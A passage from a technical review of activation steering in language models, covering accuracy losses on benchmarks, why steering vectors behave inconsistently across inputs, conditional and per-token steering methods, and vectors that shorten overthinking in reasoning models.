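The last column shows results for prompts in other languages. The concepts appeared about as strongly as in English, but the answers were less relevant to the request. On the 2B model, steering reduced relevance more than it did in English for 11 of the 13 methods that had a substantial effect in English, and reduced fluency more for 9. A developer who tests a vector only in English would therefore underestimate its side effects in other languages. The researchers did not repeat the accuracy benchmarks in these languages, so we don't know how much more accuracy, if any, is lost.

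### The same benchmark with different losses

Other experiments measured the loss of accuracy directly, and several found it was small. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how details of a dilemma sway a model, for example whether the person in danger is a stranger or a relative. They built vectors that could reduce or amplify this sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points across MMLU, HellaSwag (everyday inference) and ETHICS (moral judgments). Each time they added a vector, they rescaled the hidden state to its original length, so only its direction changed.

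*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed scores by less than 5 points on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. But one of its models scored only 22.0% on MMLU without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so that model's MMLU score could hardly have shown any damage.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that selects sparse autoencoder features for a request such as "be funny" and changes their values. They tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions and asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier study, also found that steering refusal features lowered scores on several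 benchmarks, even for harmless inputs.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, found both very small and large losses of accuracy in one experiment. They built steering vectors for eight behaviours using four methods, set the strength of each on separate data, and then measured accuracy on MMLU and three other benchmarks. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, vectors made from averages barely reduced accuracy, while PCA vectors reduced it by 14 points on MMLU and 20 on RACE, a reading test.

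| Experiment | Model | Source of the direction | Change in accuracy on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauter and Schirmer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | weighted difference of means | −1 to −3 (range over three benchmarks) |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | difference of means | +0.1 |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | probe | −5.3 |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | PCA | −14.4 |
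| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | PCA | +0.4 |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | sparse autoencoder features | −17.8 |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | sparse autoencoder features | −12.1 |

### Strength and control

A small loss of accuracy may only mean that the steering was weak. Ding and colleagues used a strength of 20 for the PCA vectors in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. In the Qwen model, MMLU accuracy stayed between 66% and 69%, compared with 68% before steering. But steering towards refusal also left the average probability of the refusing answer unchanged at 0.62. A strength of 20 may have been much smaller relative to the length of the hidden-state vectors in Qwen than in Llama.

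Steering with the difference of means appears to reduce accuracy only a little in Ding and colleagues' experiment but much more in SteerScope. Part of the reason is probably that the two experiments required different amounts of change in the model's output. Ding and colleagues needed the model to prefer one of two given answers, and their vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. SteerScope requires the model to bring an unrelated concept into open-ended text, which takes a larger change.

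Under FaithSteer-BENCH, a method preserves ability if its average accuracy falls by no more than 2 points, judged on the observed average without a confidence interval. In a comparison of two methods for steering four models towards refusal, the difference of means passed this test on every model and the probe direction failed on every model. Both methods failed the separate test for control on all four models. That test requires, among other things, that the probability of the target answer rise by at least 0.15. So the difference of means kept accuracy within the margin but did not control the behaviour well enough to pass.

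A steering vector that reduces accuracy more does not necessarily give better control. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the PCA vector was meant to raise the probability of refusal but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.60.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default strength, so the accuracy losses might be smaller at a gentler setting. They also didn't compare Auto Steer with prompting at the same level of control. Prompts that simply stated the desired trait didn't reduce accuracy, but they barely changed the behaviour either. On a 5-point scale, the 70B model's average rating rose from 3.09 to 3.11 with a prompt and to 3.57 with Auto Steer.

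On the 8B model, combining the prompt with Auto Steer gave a higher behaviour rating than Auto Steer alone (3.86 against 3.34) and higher accuracy (52.9% against 46.3%). Accuracy was still well below the unsteered model's 64.1%.

The harm can also start abruptly as steering strength increases. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their form and ignore whether the content is believable. The models' output stayed largely fluent at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 on the paper's scale, but became markedly less fluent from 0.8.

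### Which tokens receive the push

Steering every token creates many more opportunities for damage than steering one. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared the two on MMLU. The paper's method and the baselines had comparable accuracy when steering only the last token of the prompt. When steering all tokens, accuracy collapsed under the best baseline settings, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses. But the paper's own method kept most of its accuracy in both cases.

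Some methods use a rule to choose which hidden states to steer, which works only if the rule picks the right ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three such rules for steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. They lowered its MMLU score by about 3, 13 and 16 points. The rule with the largest drop relied on a boundary between honest and dishonest hidden states. In this model, neutral tokens also fell on the dishonest side, so the rule steered harmless text. The same rule lowered the score by only about 4 points when the target was compassion.

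### How much the model has to write

Studies can use the same benchmark but give the model different tasks. SteerScope scores MMLU from the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, so the model makes a single prediction and writes nothing. Sprejer and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning first, and they counted a response without a properly marked answer as wrong. Part of the accuracy loss they measured therefore comes from answers that the scoring program could not find, though such responses were usually incoherent anyway. Across all their methods, responses with the lowest coherence rating were correct 30–35% of the time, and those with the highest rating were correct 70–90% of the time.

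*MASCing* (2026) steers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many smaller networks, and compares the accuracy lost on short and long answers. In 15 combinations of model and setting, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points on MMLU, where the test scored a single prediction. It fell by 2.3 to 5.4 points on GSM8K and 3.0 to 5.9 on IFEval, where the model had to write a full response. The loss was smallest on MMLU in 14 of the 15 combinations. According to the paper, long responses lose more accuracy because steering slightly shifts the probabilities at every step, and one wrong step can spoil the result.

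Small errors from steering can add up quickly over many steps. Suppose a model would otherwise always be right, and steering adds a 0.5% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step. Accuracy would fall by half a percentage point on a one-step answer, about 5 points over ten steps ($1 - 0.995^{10}$), and about 39 points over a hundred. Models sometimes notice their mistakes, so real losses may not follow this curve, but a test of single predictions is still weak evidence of accuracy on long solutions.

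For similar reasons, *Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of models stored at reduced numerical precision, uses GSM8K as its main test of ability. It keeps MMLU as a secondary contrast and calls it "dose-blind", meaning that the score doesn't reflect the strength of the steering. It also compares capability at settings where the behavioural effect is the same, so that a method doesn't score better just because it steers weakly.

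The loss of accuracy also depends on the subject of the questions. In the work on judging arguments by their form, accuracy on factual subjects in a multilingual version of MMLU fell sharply, while accuracy on formal logic was often less affected. The vector suppressed information about content, which factual questions depend on. Averaging over all subjects would have obscured this difference.

### Models, traits and the difficulty of prediction

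Larger models often lose less accuracy, but not always. The PCA vectors of Ding and colleagues reduced accuracy far more in the 7B Llama model than in the 13B one at the same nominal strength, and Auto Steer reduced it less in the 70B model than in the 8B model. But a 70B model lost 16 points with the badly placed honesty boundary.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates hidden states towards or away from a behaviour. This largely preserved benchmark accuracy at every angle in all but one model. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose accuracy fell on every benchmark over a 120-degree range. The paper suggests that several features overlap in the plane of rotation and that smaller models are more prone to this.

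Damage from steering can also be harder to detect in small models. In SteerScope, different side-effect metrics ranked the methods less consistently on the 2B model than on the 9B model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the smaller model fails many of the harder questions even without steering, so it has fewer correct answers to lose.

Even with the same model and method, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the trait. With Auto Steer on the 8B model, Sprejer and colleagues measured 60.8% accuracy for "concise", 32.2% for "humorous" and 24.7% for "educational", the last of which is about what guessing would give. Answers to academic questions are already professional and analytical, so steering towards those traits changes little. The unsteered answers had almost no humour or emotion, so adding them required a much bigger change. That doesn't explain the low accuracy for "educational",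 since an educational tone hardly seems at odds with an exam question.

How closely a steering vector's direction matches something the model needs has so far been a poor predictor of the harm it does. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models, and found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the side effects. It proposes a separate forecasting method that ranks the likely side effects before anyone applies the vector.

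Ding and colleagues compared two refusal vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, one computed from a difference of means and the other from a probe. The two had nearly equal overlap with a direction that favours correct answers (0.078 and 0.086), but the difference-of-means vector raised average accuracy by 1.5 points, while the probe vector lowered it by 11.3. Because the overlap did not predict the change in accuracy, developers still need to run the benchmarks with the vector in place.

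### What the MATH results leave out

SteerScope tests mathematics only on level 1 of MATH, the easiest level, with 20 problems for each of 50 concepts and a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution. A test this easy would have missed the damage in Vitenko's experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, which appeared only on harder questions.

Another limit is that the size of the losses on MATH and the ranking of the methods may not carry over to reasoning models. Neither version of Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024, writes the long chains of thought typical of those models. Even Phi-4-reasoning's solution to a simple sum would have run far past SteerScope's length limit. A longer solution gives steering more chances to cause mistakes, but it also gives a reasoning model more chances to find and correct them. Gemma's short solutions to easy problems can't show which effect is larger.

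## Why does one vector help on some inputs and harm on others?

A steering vector adds the same shift to every hidden state, but the shift needed to produce the target behaviour differs from input to input. The vector works when the two shifts point in similar directions. Otherwise it has little effect or makes the behaviour less likely, and averaging over many inputs hides these failures. Researchers have tried to avoid them by steering only under certain conditions, computing a separate strength for each token, and training the model to tolerate the vector.

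### Answers that move the wrong way

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and personality. On many questions, adding the vector made the intended answer less likely, partly because the models preferred particular answer tokens, such as A over B, even though the training examples were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other.

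Braun returned to the Llama model and the same 36 behaviours to find out why. One of them is a preference for quick rewards, which a typical question tests by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question, Braun took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and checked whether adding the vector increased the difference. The difference grew on average but shrank on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

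A vector that changed the scores at random would also shrink the gap on about half of the questions, so a share of 50% suggests that the vector isn't steering the model, rather than that it is steering it in the wrong direction. The count also includes decreases too small to change the model's answer.

### Predicting which behaviours resist steering

Braun found two quantities that predict how reliably a vector works, and a developer can compute both from the hidden states already recorded to build it. The first is directional agreement. Each training pair gives a difference $\Delta_i$ between the state with the behaviour and the state without it, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. Agreement is their average cosine similarity with the vector:

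$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|s\|}$$

In the earlier worked example, the states with the behaviour were (3, 1) and (5, 1), and those without it were (1, 1) and (1, 3). Pairing them in order gives differences of (2, 0) and (4, −2), whose average is (3, −1). The differences have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.99 with this average, so the agreement is 0.97.

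Now suppose the differences were (7, −1) and (−1, −1). Their average is still (3, −1), so the steering vector is the same. But the cosine similarities are 0.98 and −0.45, and the agreement is only 0.27. For inputs like the second pair, the vector points partly away from the behaviour.

Disagreement also shortens the vector, because opposing differences cancel. If all the differences had the same length, the ratio of that length to the vector's length would be 1 divided by the agreement. Braun found that the ratio averaged about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable, which would correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even for the most steerable behaviours, the differences are far from all pointing in the same direction.

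The second predictor measures how well the vector separates the two sets of training states. It uses only each state's component along the vector:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average components with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. In the worked example, the components are 2.53 and 4.43 with the behaviour and 0.63 and 0 without it. The averages are 3.16 apart and the variances are 0.9 and 0.1, so $d' = 3.16/0.71 \approx 4.5$. A small $d'$ means the two sets overlap, so no single push can move most states from one set to the other without overshooting or falling short.

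Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of both quantities went with larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. But raising the agreement does not necessarily make a vector more reliable. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that adding instructions or examples of the behaviour increased agreement, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the rest. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different prompts had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual questions were much less consistent.

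A direction that separates two classes well may not control the model's behaviour either. Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, trained a probe that told logically valid conclusions from invalid ones with 82% accuracy at the best layer of Qwen3-8B. When they pushed the hidden states along the direction they had found, the model's preference for the valid option fell from 3.96 to 2.40 on their scale at the highest strength. A random direction of the same size had a similar effect, lowering it to 2.13.

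These predictors apply to whole behaviours. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict whether steering will succeed on an individual output, by comparing the hidden states of the first few generated tokens with and without steering. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.7, averaged over the possible outcomes. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of cases that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. A developer could use these predictions to stop a failing run early, but the classifier would make many errors.

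### Does a direction have one meaning?

Steering with a fixed vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests two more specific claims made by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first is that concepts combine by addition, so the state for informal text about Monday contains the informality direction plus the Monday direction. The second is that length along a direction represents intensity, so the state for text that is only probably about Monday has a smaller component in the Monday direction.

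Hewitt found counterexamples to both in ordinary language models. In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector $v$ and four strengths $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_4$ such that each $\alpha_i v$ steered the model for a different task, such as making responses negative in tone. Each strength affected only its own task. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

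A few artificial neurons are enough to make a network respond only to a certain range of strengths. Consider the function

$$r(x) = \max(0, x-1) - 2\max(0, x-2) + \max(0, x-3)$$

Suppose the response is a function of the state's position $x$ along the steering direction. It is zero up to $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 2$, and returns to zero at $x = 3$. Four such functions centred on different values could switch on four behaviours along the same direction. Real models may do something more complicated, but this kind of response would also explain why the same push has opposite effects on different inputs. Adding 1 to a state at $x = 1$ raises the response from 0 to 1, while adding 1 to a state at $x = 2$ lowers it from 1 to 0.

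The result refutes the claim that a direction always has one meaning and that changing the strength only changes how much of it is present. A developer who has tested a vector at one strength therefore can't assume that half the strength will give a milder version of the same behaviour. Some directions may still keep one meaning over a useful range of strengths, as Hewitt acknowledges. Steering often works in both directions, as it did for the reasoning habits that Venhoff and colleagues studied.

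Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so one objection is that they may be unnatural in a way that averages of hidden states are not. Hewitt replies that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, that optimised vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and unnatural vectors should define it. This is a fair challenge, but the experiments don't show how often an ordinary difference of means behaves like Hewitt's vectors.

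### Edits that stay in the attention cache

Steering can also become less reliable as the text grows, because the model processes later tokens using hidden states that steering has already changed. In each attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, then uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of their values. The software caches the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Steering at one layer changes the keys and values that later layers compute from the steered state, and those changed entries stay in the cache.

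For the values, one can write down the effect. If $W$ is the matrix that produces them, and one leaves out the rescaling that models apply before attention, then

$$W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

The extra term $\alpha Wv$ is the same for every steered token. If a share $f$ of the attention weight falls on steered tokens, attention adds $f\alpha Wv$ to the current state, in addition to any steering applied directly to the current token. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) derives a term of this kind and finds that, in three models, refusal vectors act mainly through the values and hardly at all through the queries or keys.

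The queries and keys may still matter for side effects. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that steering that changes the queries often draws attention away from tokens the task depends on, and more so as the strength increases. Attention moves only if steering changes some attention scores more than others, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give two tokens weights of 73% and 27%, and raising the second score by 2 reverses the weights. If the first token is a number needed for the next step of a calculation, the model may now use the wrong number. This finding is compatible with the refusal study, which traced the paths that produce refusals, because the paths that damage other abilities may be different.

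The results of steering at every token can deteriorate quickly over a conversation. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept. The share fell from 36% to 10% with an ordinary difference-of-means vector, but only from 93% to 80% with their filtered vector, which removes directions shared with other concepts. The cache may be one cause of the decline, but each reply also stays in the conversation as text, and a badly written reply can make the next one worse.

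Vitenko tested the cache more directly. The vector against re-checking acted at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, or 3–5% of the tokens. It removed 99–100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and the edited cache states had very little effect on later tokens. If attention were spread evenly, $f$ would be 0.03 to 0.05 here, compared with nearly 1 when the software steers every token. A persistent edit is therefore not harmful in itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) relies on persistence by editing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, and reports that this is less sensitive to the choice of strength than steering at every token.

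### Steering only when a condition holds

If a vector helps on some inputs and harms on others, the obvious remedy is to use it only where it helps. Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering, or CAST, in 2025, with refusal as their main application. The method compares the current hidden state with a condition vector $c$, which is built from examples where the condition holds. In the form that Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) give in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, the rule is

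$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity is the cosine between $h$ and its projection onto $c$, and $\theta$ is a threshold that the developer sets.

Valentino and colleagues needed a condition because their vector had opposite effects on two kinds of input. They asked models whether the conclusion of a short argument follows from its premises. Models tend to accept believable conclusions even when they don't follow, such as "Students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors." To compute the vector, they subtracted the model's average internal state for wrong answers from its average for right ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding this vector improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. No fixed strength gave a better balance of accuracy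 and bias than no steering.

They therefore let the hidden state determine the sign. Their adaptation of CAST compares the state with one average for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. Their own method, K-CAST, keeps all the training states and takes a vote among the $k$ with the highest cosine similarity to the current state:

$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{neighbours}} y_j\Big), \qquad h' = h - \hat{y}\,\alpha v$$

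The label $y_j$ is +1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one. If three of five neighbours are valid, the labels sum to 1 and the software subtracts the vector. If only two are valid, it adds the vector. Keeping the individual states preserves detail that averaging them would lose.

The table shows results for the two models that did not respond to steering at a fixed strength. "Bias" combines the accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones, so lower is better.

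| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B: bias | Qwen 2.5 3B: accuracy | Qwen 2.5 3B: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.8% | 17.5 | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The gain of nearly 15 points on Llama is large, but the condition K-CAST checks, whether the argument is valid, is also the answer to the question. The vote estimates validity, and steering then makes the model more likely to answer accordingly. The improvement may come mostly from a good validity classifier, with steering passing its output to the model. Comparing K-CAST with the accuracy of the vote alone would show whether this is so. Most reasoning problems have no set of labelled examples from which the answer could be estimated this way.

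### A gate that opened almost every time

Cho and Kweon tried a version of K-CAST on a different task, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat had to pick the valid conclusion from several options, most of them fallacies. This version used the nearest-neighbour vote to decide at each token whether to steer, and it steered on 98% of tokens. Both models' preference for the valid option fell, from 3.96 to 0.74 in Qwen3-8B and from 4.87 to 4.00 in Llama-2.

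The reference states came from short conclusion sentences, while the task consisted of longer text with several options. The classifier separated the reference sentences well, with a score of 0.88, but it marked nearly every token of the task for steering. The labels were also poor. GPT-4o-mini wrote the conclusions labelled valid, but a second model accepted only 28% of a sample as strictly valid. The experiment also did not exactly repeat that of Valentino and colleagues, who steered only at the last token of the input and used the vote to choose the sign.

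Cho and Kweon then wrote their own arguments so that the reference and task data came from the same distribution. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 97.5% to 100%, a gain of one correct answer on a test set of 40 arguments. This gain came from removing the direction for believability, and it doesn't show that the gate worked. Llama-2 answered "no" to every argument and stayed at 50%.

### Steering when failure is likely

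A gate can work without the right answer if it can predict when the model will get the question wrong. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in AdaRAS, a method that acts on individual neurons in the small neural network inside each layer. They sampled correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, then subtracted each neuron's average activation on the incorrect solutions from its average on the correct ones. From the neurons whose average was positive for one group and negative for the other, they selected the 50 with the largest differences.

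If $a$ lists a layer's neuron activations and $S$ holds the differences for the selected neurons and zeros elsewhere, the layer's output becomes

$$W(a + \alpha S) = Wa + \alpha WS$$

The matrix $W$ turns the neurons' activations into a change to the hidden state. The second term does not depend on the input, so AdaRAS in effect adds a fixed steering vector in every layer with selected neurons.

AdaRAS steers only if a separate classifier, using activations from the prompt, predicts that the unsteered model will fail. On AIME problems, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that 83% of the time it gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen problem the model fails than to a randomly chosen one the model solves.

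Even an imperfect classifier can improve results by limiting steering to the answers it flags as likely failures. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and steering every answer would correct 8 mistakes but spoil 6 right answers, for a net gain of 2. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 could catch 75% of failures while wrongly flagging 25% of successes. If its errors were unrelated to the effect of steering, steering only the flagged answers would on average correct 6 mistakes and spoil 1.5 right answers, for a net gain of 4.5.

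Dong and colleagues report gains of more than 13 percentage points on AIME for Qwen3-1.7B. They had set aside some problems to find the neurons, which left 23 problems from 2024 and 22 from 2025. Converted to correct answers, their results are:

| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 (of 23) | AIME 2025 (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Steering random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| AdaRAS without the classifier | 13 | 10 |
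| AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |

AdaRAS solved three more problems on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and the classifier accounts for one of the three in 2024 and two in 2025. The gains were smaller on larger benchmarks: 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.8 on GSM8K. When the researchers added the same kind of gate to a vector built from a probe, it solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AIME 2025.

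Dong and colleagues obtained these results with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. On the larger Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, AdaRAS gained 8.7 points on AIME 2024 and 13.6 on AIME 2025 under greedy decoding. When they used Qwen's recommended settings, which draw tokens at random, and averaged four runs, the gains shrank to about 1.1 points on each set, mainly because the unsteered model did much better. AdaRAS may therefore mostly repair errors that greedy decoding makes more common.

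### A different strength at every token

Gates make a yes-or-no choice, or choose a sign, but the strength can also vary continuously with the hidden state. The simplest rule sets the state's component along a unit-length vector $v$ to a chosen level $t$:

$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

The strength, $t - h \cdot v$, falls linearly as the state's component along $v$ grows, so a state that already shows the behaviour gets a smaller push. Setting $t = 0$ removes the direction. In the worked example, the state (3, 4) has a component of 1.58 along $v$, and the states without the behaviour average 0.32. Setting $t = 0.32$ moves the state to (1.8, 4.4), which avoids the overshoot of a fixed subtraction.

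Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) argue in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt does not make the component uniform in this way. They had models write answers under a steering prompt, then ran the same answers through the models without the prompt and compared the hidden states. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, and they saw similar patterns for other traits and models.

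Their method, prompt steering replacement or PSR, learns to imitate this pattern:

$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

PSR learns the direction $z$, the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$, for example, the state (3, 4) gets a strength of 1, while (1, 3) gets zero and stays unchanged. PSR therefore acts as a gate that leaves some states alone and steers the others with a strength that grows linearly from zero. Training either brings the steered hidden states close to those produced by the prompt or maximises the probability of the prompted answers. A penalty stops PSR from learning a strength of zero everywhere.

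PSR assumes that a prompt acts along one direction and that the model's current state reveals how strongly it should act. Heyman and Vandeputte say this does not hold for every instruction. A-PSR, the version that acts at every layer, is the most effective activation method in SteerScope. The training objective does not include correct reasoning, and the optional filter on training answers checks only whether they show the trait and are coherent. PSR can therefore also learn to imitate a prompt that makes the model worse at mathematics.

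Choosing the strength well is not always enough. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) steers models between languages and sets the strength separately for each hidden state. As an upper bound, it also tests the best possible strength for each input. For some inputs, mostly those where the model is partway through an English word, no strength makes it continue in another language.

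### Training the model to tolerate the vector

An earlier method, KL-then-steer, changes the model instead of the vector. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland et al., 2024) proposed training the model before steering is used, so that its outputs on ordinary text stay close to normal, as measured by KL divergence, even with the vector added. For example, if the model normally gives "Next" a probability of 0.9 and "Wait" 0.1, and the vector changes both to 0.5, training would push the steered probabilities back towards 0.9 and 0.1.

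The choice of ordinary text acts much like a gate, because it determines where the vector is trained to have no effect. If the text included inputs on which the behaviour is supposed to change, training would cancel the steering there too. Keeping outputs close to normal on everyday requests does not guarantee the same on long mathematical solutions unless the training data include them.

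## Can reasoning be shortened without losing correct answers?

On grade-school problems, a steering vector can cut a small model's output nearly in half while lowering accuracy by less than one point. On competition problems, the same vector shortens the output far less and lowers accuracy by several points. Most of a model's re-checks of its own work change nothing, but a few correct mistakes, and two attempts to suppress only the useless re-checks have failed.

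### Why models re-check settled answers

Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that runs longer than a problem needs. One way to measure it is to find the step where the correct answer first appears. In *DyCon* (2026), which tested several reasoning models, that step typically came in the first third to half of the reasoning. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar measure but doesn't assume that every later token is redundant. The pattern also depends on the task. On graph problems, *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that models seldom wrote much after reaching the correct answer, but spent a large part of their reasoning on checks along the way.

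Vitenko measured the effect of the checks in 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote to MATH training questions of levels 3 to 5. Each paragraph with a doubt marker started an episode of up to four paragraphs. Vitenko interrupted the model before and after each episode and forced it to answer.

| Answer before the episode | Answer after it | Share of 43,539 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 55.6% |
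| right | right | 41.4% |
| wrong | right | 1.8% |
| right | wrong | 1.2% |

About 3% of episodes corrected a wrong answer, and about 3% made a right answer wrong. These labels are rough because a check that doesn't change the answer may still prevent a later mistake.

The model seems to start checking once it has an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Vitenko used a second model to describe Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states in words. The descriptions contained the word "answer" in about 60% of cases just before a paragraph expressing doubt, but in only 22.5% before an ordinary one. Vitenko suspects that this habit comes from reinforcement learning, but did not test this. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, argue that reinforcement learning teaches models to reflect but not when reflection is necessary.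 That would make sense if the reward depends only on the final answer, since an extra check that does no harm to the answer would not lower the reward. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes ignore an instruction to answer directly, or discard a correct answer that the user has supplied and start reasoning again.

Making a model check more doesn't obviously help either. When Vitenko reversed the vector that discourages re-checking and applied it at a quarter of its usual strength, the number of doubtful paragraphs per solution rose from 28.7 to 53.2. Accuracy changed by −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.3.

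### Vectors, word bans, early stops and prompts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, built a vector by sorting the paragraphs of a model's reasoning into three kinds: execution, which carries the solution forward; reflection, which checks it; and transition, which switches to another approach. Keywords do the sorting. A paragraph that starts with "Wait" or contains "make sure" counts as reflection, for example, and one that starts with "Alternatively" counts as transition. The researchers ran each model on 1,000 MATH training questions, recorded the hidden states at the paragraph breaks and computed

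$$S = \mu_{\text{execution}} - \mu_{\text{reflection or transition}}$$

While the model writes, software adds $S$ to the hidden state at every paragraph break. Accuracy depends heavily on the direction. When Chen and colleagues weakened execution instead, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 fell from 85.8% to 65.0%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, compared two groups of questions. In the first group, all five of a model's attempts ran past 16,000 tokens and contained more than 20 hesitation words. In the second, all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and contained none. The difference between the groups' mean hidden states gave a direction $r$. At every token and layer, they subtracted $\alpha$ times the hidden state's component along $r$, so $\alpha = 1$ would remove that component. Raising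 $\alpha$ shortened the output at first, but beyond 1.5 the output grew longer again. When asked which power of 4 equals 8, the model wrote a 1 followed by an endless row of zeros. They attributed this to noise in the vector. They then kept only the part of $r$ that lies along the few directions in which the hidden states vary most, and the cleaned vector worked at strengths of 0.3 to 0.7.

The two sets of hidden states differ in more than overthinking. The long group's states come from a hesitation word in the middle of the reasoning, while the short group's come from the end of the prompt. The long group's questions were presumably harder too. The vector may therefore also encode position and difficulty.

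NoWait, a method from Wang and colleagues, bans words that often mark a new turn in a model's reasoning. To find them, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected the most common ones, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check". For each model, they then listed every token that contains one of these words and removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". During generation, NoWait gives the listed tokens a very low score, so the model almost never picks them. Models still do some checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded a root of an equation because it did not fit the problem. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the scores of such words, without banning them, led models to phrase more of their checks in other ways.

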